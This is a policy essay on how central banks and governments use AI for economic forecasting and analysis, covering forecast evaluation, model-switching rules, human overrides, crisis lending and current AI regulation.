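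An agent trained in a single fitted economy, like Hinterlang and Tänzer's, in effect follows a plug-in rule. Training it in many economies, each appearing in proportion to how plausible the evidence makes it, would approximate a Bayes rule. Reinforcement learning can do this with complicated nonlinear simulators, whereas Kitagawa and Martinalli's formulas rely on a linear model. But both methods cover only the possibilities that someone has included. The 2006 model had output, inflation, commodity prices and interest rates, but no house prices or bank debt, so nobody could have used it to judge whether higher rates in 2006 would have made the coming financial crisis milder or started it sooner.

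Kitagawa and Martinalli show that a central bank that can revise its decisions has a reason to experiment, because today's interest rate affects how much it will learn from next quarter's data. In the simple example, the bank would find out whether interest rates work by raising them 2 points, but not by leaving them unchanged. An agent trained in many simulators could learn to experiment like this if it wasn't told which one it was in. In a real economy, random shocks would make the result less clear, the central bank might wait a year or more for it, and some people could lose their jobs in the meantime.

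## What oversight do these limits call for?

Public bodies use AI for drafting, analysis and forecasting, but officials still make decisions such as setting taxes and interest rates, as far as these bodies' own documents and recent surveys show. How much supervision each use needs depends partly on how soon someone would notice a mistake. An official can check a summary against the original document in an hour, but may wait years to learn that a forecasting model has stopped working.

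### What public bodies use AI for now

Much of the AI use in central banks and government involves text. BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026) reports that central banks increasingly explore and use generative AI in economic analysis, statistics, financial supervision and payments oversight. BIS (2025) had described them as experimenting with it for tasks such as information retrieval. Elsewhere in government, AI use is often informal and limited to individual tasks, according to a survey of 60 economies in the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* Staff have gained access to AI tools faster than their employers have written guidance on using them.

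Economists can now have a coding agent write and run their statistical programs. In November 2026, the BIS published a framework for this in which an off-the-shelf coding agent reads plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a library of tested code (Perez-Cruz, 2026, *MaRCo@BIS*). An economist who asks for a standard VAR should then get a version that someone has checked, rather than one the agent wrote unaided.

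Checked specifications are useful because code can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave language models 40 tasks in three statistical languages. Letting a model run and revise its own code raised the success rate from 79% to 97% in one version of the results. This removed most failures but only some of the wrong estimates, probably because a wrong estimate, unlike a crash, doesn't produce an error message.

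Running many analyses quickly also makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. Suppose an agent tries 100 worthless forecasting models, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test. The chance that at least one passes is 99.4%, and an economist who sees only that model may think it works. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) tested a remedy on the problem of combining forecasts. The agent logs everything it tries and searches within set limits, and its choice must then hold up on data from outside the search.

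#### A forecasting model at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) has used a machine-learning model of inflation in preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is a quantile regression forest, which builds many decision trees that sort past periods by conditions such as wage growth and firms' pricing plans. It then uses inflation in the periods most like the present one to estimate a range of likely outcomes as well as an average. The ECB's version selects from 60 variables.

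Staff compare this range with their own projection. For the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range for core inflation (which leaves out energy and food) lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the range.

This is encouraging, but it covers only four quarters, and two of the people reporting it also helped build the model. The model also sometimes had newer data than the projections did, because staff update it several times a quarter but publish projections only once. In a longer evaluation, *Density forecasts of inflation*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes found the model competitive with the best linear models and with survey forecasts. A standard forest of this kind can't forecast a value higher than any in its training data, so it would be a poor guide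 to an unprecedented surge.

According to *Economics 2026* (2026), a survey by the trade publication Central Banking, most central bank economists still prefer older tools. They forecast mainly with time-series models and semi-structural models, which combine some economic theory with fitted relations, and use AI as a complement. But in Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023.

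#### Decisions

Central banks expect AI to have its largest effect in cybersecurity and a much smaller one in monetary policy, according to *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (CEO Magazyn Polska, 2026), a press report on the BIS's findings. Cova (2026) says in the BIS report *AI readiness in central banks* that AI could support a wide range of central banks' activities.

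The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, surveyed ten central banks that together manage about $6.5 trillion. NDTV reported that AI was not a core part of operations at most of them, and that the banks that had adopted it most were the most cautious. One participant said that "decisions must remain with people". The banks that used AI mostly had it summarise data or scan markets, according to finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*. The sample is small, and investing reserves is a different job from setting interest rates, but the banks' caution is consistent with the BIS's findings.

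### Where AI suits a financial authority

It may be harder to keep AI out of decisions than these officials expect. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that if an authority can't follow how an AI reached its advice, taking the advice may differ little from letting the AI decide. The paper proposes judging each use of AI by six questions about the task. The table applies four of them to routine supervision, such as checking banks' risk management or looking for fraud, and to policy for preventing and resolving financial crises.

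| Question | Routine supervision | Crisis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Plenty | A typical rich country has a crisis one year in 43 |
| Do the rules stay fixed? | Mostly, for as long as a decision takes | No, markets and regulations keep changing |
| Is the objective clear? | Mostly written in the rulebook | Vague, such as "ensure financial stability" |
| Would a mistake be catastrophic? | Rarely | Possibly |

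Danielsson and Uthemann also ask whether the authority makes its decisions alone and whether anyone can trace responsibility for mistakes. In a crisis, a central bank usually has to act with a finance ministry and other regulators. If an AI's advice passes through all of them and a sound bank fails, each can blame another, or the software. A bank challenging the decision in court would need an explanation a judge could understand, which the AI might not be able to give.

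Warnings are also hard to use because crises are rare. Suppose a system warns of 80% of crises and gives a false alarm in 10% of other years, which would be an excellent record. Over 43 years with one crisis, it would average 0.8 correct alarms and 4.2 false ones. About five in six alarms would be false, and a government that acted on all of them would restrict lending in about one year in nine.

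The same questions apply to the three tasks of economic forecasting. A nowcast has monthly data and a clear objective, its mistakes do little harm, and staff soon learn whether it was right. A forecast of inflation two years ahead under the present policy has weaker data, and the rules it depends on are more likely to change. Predicting the effects of a new national tax does badly on nearly every question, since there may be no earlier case to learn from.

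Danielsson and Uthemann wrote when language models were far weaker, and their remark that AI does not reason as people do is less convincing now. But their argument about crises doesn't depend on that remark. Every serious crisis differs from earlier ones in important ways, partly because regulators have closed the gaps that caused the earlier ones, so an AI that reasoned better would still lack the data it needed.

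#### How trust spreads

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, worry that officials will see AI do well at simple tasks and then give it harder ones, especially if this saves money on experts. The longer AI runs something important, the harder it becomes to switch off, because fewer people understand how to do the work without it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, compare giving AI harder tasks to the Peter principle, in which organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. Officials would rely on AI most in a crisis, when it is least reliable.

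So far this is more a prediction than an observation. The surveys suggest that central banks have kept AI to easier tasks, which is mild evidence against it. But the World Bank found informal use in governments, which mildly supports it. An analyst who quietly asks a chatbot what a tax change would do has already moved from using AI for drafting to using it for policy advice, and a minister reading the briefing would not know.

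Authorities also have reason to adopt AI faster, because a supervisor with no experience of it will struggle to judge a bank's AI systems. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which only two in ten regulators reported advanced use of AI. Financial firms were adopting it at more than twice the regulators' rate.

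### Why a track record can't settle the matter

Waiting for an economic AI model to prove trustworthy through its forecasts takes too long. That test works for weather models, which make a forecast every day.

Suppose a central bank compares an AI's quarterly forecasts with its staff's, and the AI's true RMSFE is 10% lower. How many quarters would the bank need to be reasonably sure of this? In units of the staff's typical error, the standard deviation of the errors is 1 for the staff and 0.9 for the AI. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve around zero and are independent from one quarter to the next, and that the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the same shocks surprise both.

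The average squared errors are 1 and 0.81, a difference of 0.19. This difference varies a great deal from quarter to quarter. Under these assumptions its variance is

2 × 1⁴ + 2 × 0.9⁴ − 4 × (0.8 × 0.9)² = 1.24

A one-sided test at the 5% level requires the average difference to be 1.645 standard errors above zero. To have an 80% chance of passing (statisticians call this 80% power), the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. The number of quarters is therefore

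n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 1.24 / 0.19² ≈ 212

or 53 years. If the bank stopped after ten years, it would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the improvement. The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes of improvement.

| True reduction in RMSFE | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 858 | 214 |
| 10% | 212 | 53 |
| 20% | 56 | 14 |
| 30% | 29 | 7 |

A 53-year trial that finished today would have started in late 1973, as the first oil shock hit. It would have run through the inflation of the 1970s, the long calm after 1984, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. By the end, nobody would still be using the model tested at the start. A typical rich country would have had only about one financial crisis in that time.

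Some of the assumptions are generous. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so an unexpected shock throws off four in a row. If each error is the sum of four equally large quarterly surprises, the number of quarters needed rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × (0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25²) = 2.75, to about 583, or 146 years. But if the two forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.95, the comparison would be more precise, and 17 years would be enough for quarterly forecasts.

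A bank can also gather evidence faster by testing a model on many series at once. MACROCAST was tested on 123, and its median improvement one month ahead was about 3%, which would take some 200 years to confirm on a single monthly series. Pooling makes a general advantage much easier to establish, but the series all go through the same recessions, and an average advantage doesn't guarantee one on the series that a policymaker cares about.

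AI may change the economy during any such trial. In *AI and monetary policy*, a July speech, ECB Executive Board member Lane (2026) finds it uncertain whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate of interest, the rate that balances saving and investment. The effect depends, for example, on how soon households start spending the higher incomes they expect and on how much of the investment happens in Europe. A model with a perfect record up to 2025 would have learned from an economy in which little of this change had started.

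Even conclusive evidence that a model forecasts well would not show that it can predict the effects of a different policy. An authority therefore has to decide how far to use AI long before the evidence is complete, and to use it in ways that limit the damage from a mistake.

### Matching safeguards to failures

No single check covers every way an economic model can fail. The next table pairs each failure with the safeguard that addresses it most directly.

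| Failure | Safeguard | Have people tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has already read about the outcome | Log forecasts before the outcome | Yes, in live contests and a six-month trial of nowcasts |
| The backtest uses figures published later | Backtest on data vintages | Yes, including MACROCAST |
| The model works only in the regime it learned from | Test it on regimes held out of training | Yes, but mainly in simulated economies |
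| A complicated model adds nothing | Run a simple benchmark alongside | Yes, widely |
| Staff keep using a model after a structural break | Agree in advance when to set it aside | Statisticians have the tools, but the ECB's account mentions no such rule |
| The policy's estimated effect is wrong | Take small, reversible steps | Yes, by central banks, though not with AI choosing the steps |
| Every model makes the same mistake | Use varied models | Partly |
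| Nobody answers for the decision | Name an official who does | Officials already decide, but the effect of naming one is untested |

Researchers could test models much more often on regimes held out of their training data. For instance, they could train a model without any data from 1973 to 1982 and see how it handles high inflation, or leave out one country's switch to an inflation target and have the model predict what followed. Each test would be a single case, but a model that failed most of them would be easy to reject. This approach suits numerical models better than language models, because the fake-date tests suggest that language models can't be relied on to ignore what they have read about the missing years.

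#### When to stop using a model

Staff can detect a model that has gone badly wrong much sooner than they can prove that one model is slightly better than another, which takes decades. Suppose a model's quarterly errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and staff agree to set the model aside whenever the average of its last four errors is more than 1.25 points from zero. If nothing is wrong, the average will cross this limit by chance in about 1% of quarters.

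If a location shift makes every forecast 2 points too low, the chance of exceeding the limit is 31% two quarters after the shift, 69% after three and 93% after four. If the shift makes forecasts only half a point too low, the chance is 7% after four quarters. The rule therefore protects against large failures but does little about small ones, which is probably better than the reverse.

Staff should also agree beforehand on what replaces the model, such as the simple benchmark they have been running alongside it. Otherwise they will have to choose a replacement during a crisis, and someone will argue that the errors were a one-off. Sometimes this will be true, as when the errors came from an energy shock that has already passed. Setting the model aside would then be a mistake, but a fairly minor one if the benchmark is nearly as accurate and staff keep the model running in the background.

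#### The trouble with small steps

Small steps limit the harm from a wrong estimate and give the authority a chance to learn. Lane similarly recommends dealing with AI's effects on the economy by letting monetary policy respond to the data as they arrive.

But people respond to a reversible policy differently from a permanent one. A government that tried Lucas's investment tax credit for a year and then projected the result would badly overestimate the effect of making it permanent. Other decisions, such as whether to rescue a large bank, can't be tested on a small scale. For these decisions, varied models are more useful than a trial, since an official who sees them disagree at least learns that past data aren't enough to answer the question.

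Variety is hard to achieve when a few companies supply most of the models. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the industry relied on OpenAI, Global News reported. Just over half of respondents used Google's models and a little over a third used Anthropic's, so many organisations use more than one supplier. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the high cost of building leading models to produce a "risk monoculture", in which firms with different aims react in the same way because they share a view of risk. Central banks could reduce the problem for their own forecasts by keeping a few models that aren't based on neural networks, as most central banks do now.

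### When people overrule the model

Experts learn from the same short history as the AI and have missed most recessions themselves, so requiring them to approve every AI forecast could bring their errors back into the forecasts. Most proposals for oversight still assume that an expert should be able to overrule the AI.

Adjusting a model's forecast can make it less accurate. If an official raises a forecast by 1 point, the new forecast is closer only if the outcome is more than half a point above the original. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the official has no information that the model lacks. Then the adjustment improves the forecast only 31% of the time and doubles the average squared error from 1 to 2.

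The best-known evidence on whether people improve computer forecasts by adjusting them comes from Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009), who studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, but small ones often made them worse. This is probably because staff made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when they just felt like changing something. Upward adjustments were also less reliable than downward ones, which suggests wishful thinking.

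It's hard to say how far this applies to central banks, whose staff have more training but fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. The economic evidence is mixed. In 2025, the ECB's model twice correctly indicated that the staff's projection was too low. But the Czech National Bank's economists were as accurate as its models at nowcasting, and human forecasters seem to have an advantage when a policy shift changes the regime, since they may know something that isn't in the model's data.

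This is a reason to let officials override the AI's forecasts but require them to justify each change. An official who changes a forecast would have to write down which fact the model lacked, and staff would keep both forecasts and score them later. The official's record would accumulate as slowly as the AI's, though a department that forecasts dozens of series could learn within a few years whether its routine adjustments improve its forecasts. Overrides during crises will always be too rare to evaluate this way.

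#### Crises that move too fast for people

Danielsson and Uthemann make a more radical objection to human approval, which is that the delay it adds could help to cause a crisis. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to hold its assets or sell before the others do. Banks that use AI could all decide within minutes, and a crisis that once took days or weeks might be over in hours. If their AI systems predict that a central bank will respond slowly, selling first becomes the safer choice.

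They recommend that central banks commit to lend automatically when certain market indicators cross set levels. Officials would still choose the levels and the collateral borrowers must provide, but they would do so in calm conditions and be accountable for the rule instead of for each loan.

There is a good case for an automatic facility where speed is the problem, but no crisis has yet tested one in AI-driven markets. It also creates the kind of moral hazard that Clayton and Coppola describe, and if a loan depends on a price falling to a set level, someone may have a reason to push the price down to that level. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge the moral hazard and suggest addressing it through collateral rules. The thresholds would be based on past crises, so officials would need to review them whenever markets changed.

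Unlike fast lending decisions, changes to interest rates, taxes and benefits take weeks or months, which leaves plenty of time for an official to read the forecasts, ask why they differ and take responsibility for the choice. To do this well, the official needs to know why a forecast changed. The Central Bank of Ireland notes that in policymaking the source of a revision is often almost as important as the number. Arce and colleagues can trace the revisions to their 2025 inflation forecasts to wages and firms' expected selling prices. This helps staff question a forecast, although the factors that changed the forecast may not be the ones that changed inflation.

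### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main rules on AI mostly cover decisions about particular people or firms and barely address economic forecasting or the choice of policy.

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for a list of high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits and scoring a person's creditworthiness. Suppliers of these systems must test and document them, and organisations that use them must assign trained people who can overrule them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to December 2027 at the latest. The list does not include systems that forecast inflation or recommend an interest rate, so the date makes little difference to a central bank's economists.

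A memorandum issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal. These requirements would clearly cover an AI that decided disability claims, but usually not one that forecast unemployment for a budget, even though an error in that budget could affect far more people.

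Rules on model risk come closer to what forecasting needs. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance for banks to compare a model's predictions with outcomes and have it challenged by qualified people who had not built it. But the guidance was written for commercial banks, not the Federal Reserve's own forecasters. Singapore's October 2026 guidelines also apply to financial institutions, which can adopt approaches in proportion to their risks, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026).

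BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* recommends that central banks adapt their existing risk management to cover their own use of AI. This usually involves three "lines of defence": the staff who use a model manage its risks, a separate risk team checks them, and internal auditors check both. The report also proposes ten practical actions. Because it is advice, each central bank decides how much of it to follow and whether to let outsiders see its forecasts before the outcomes are known.
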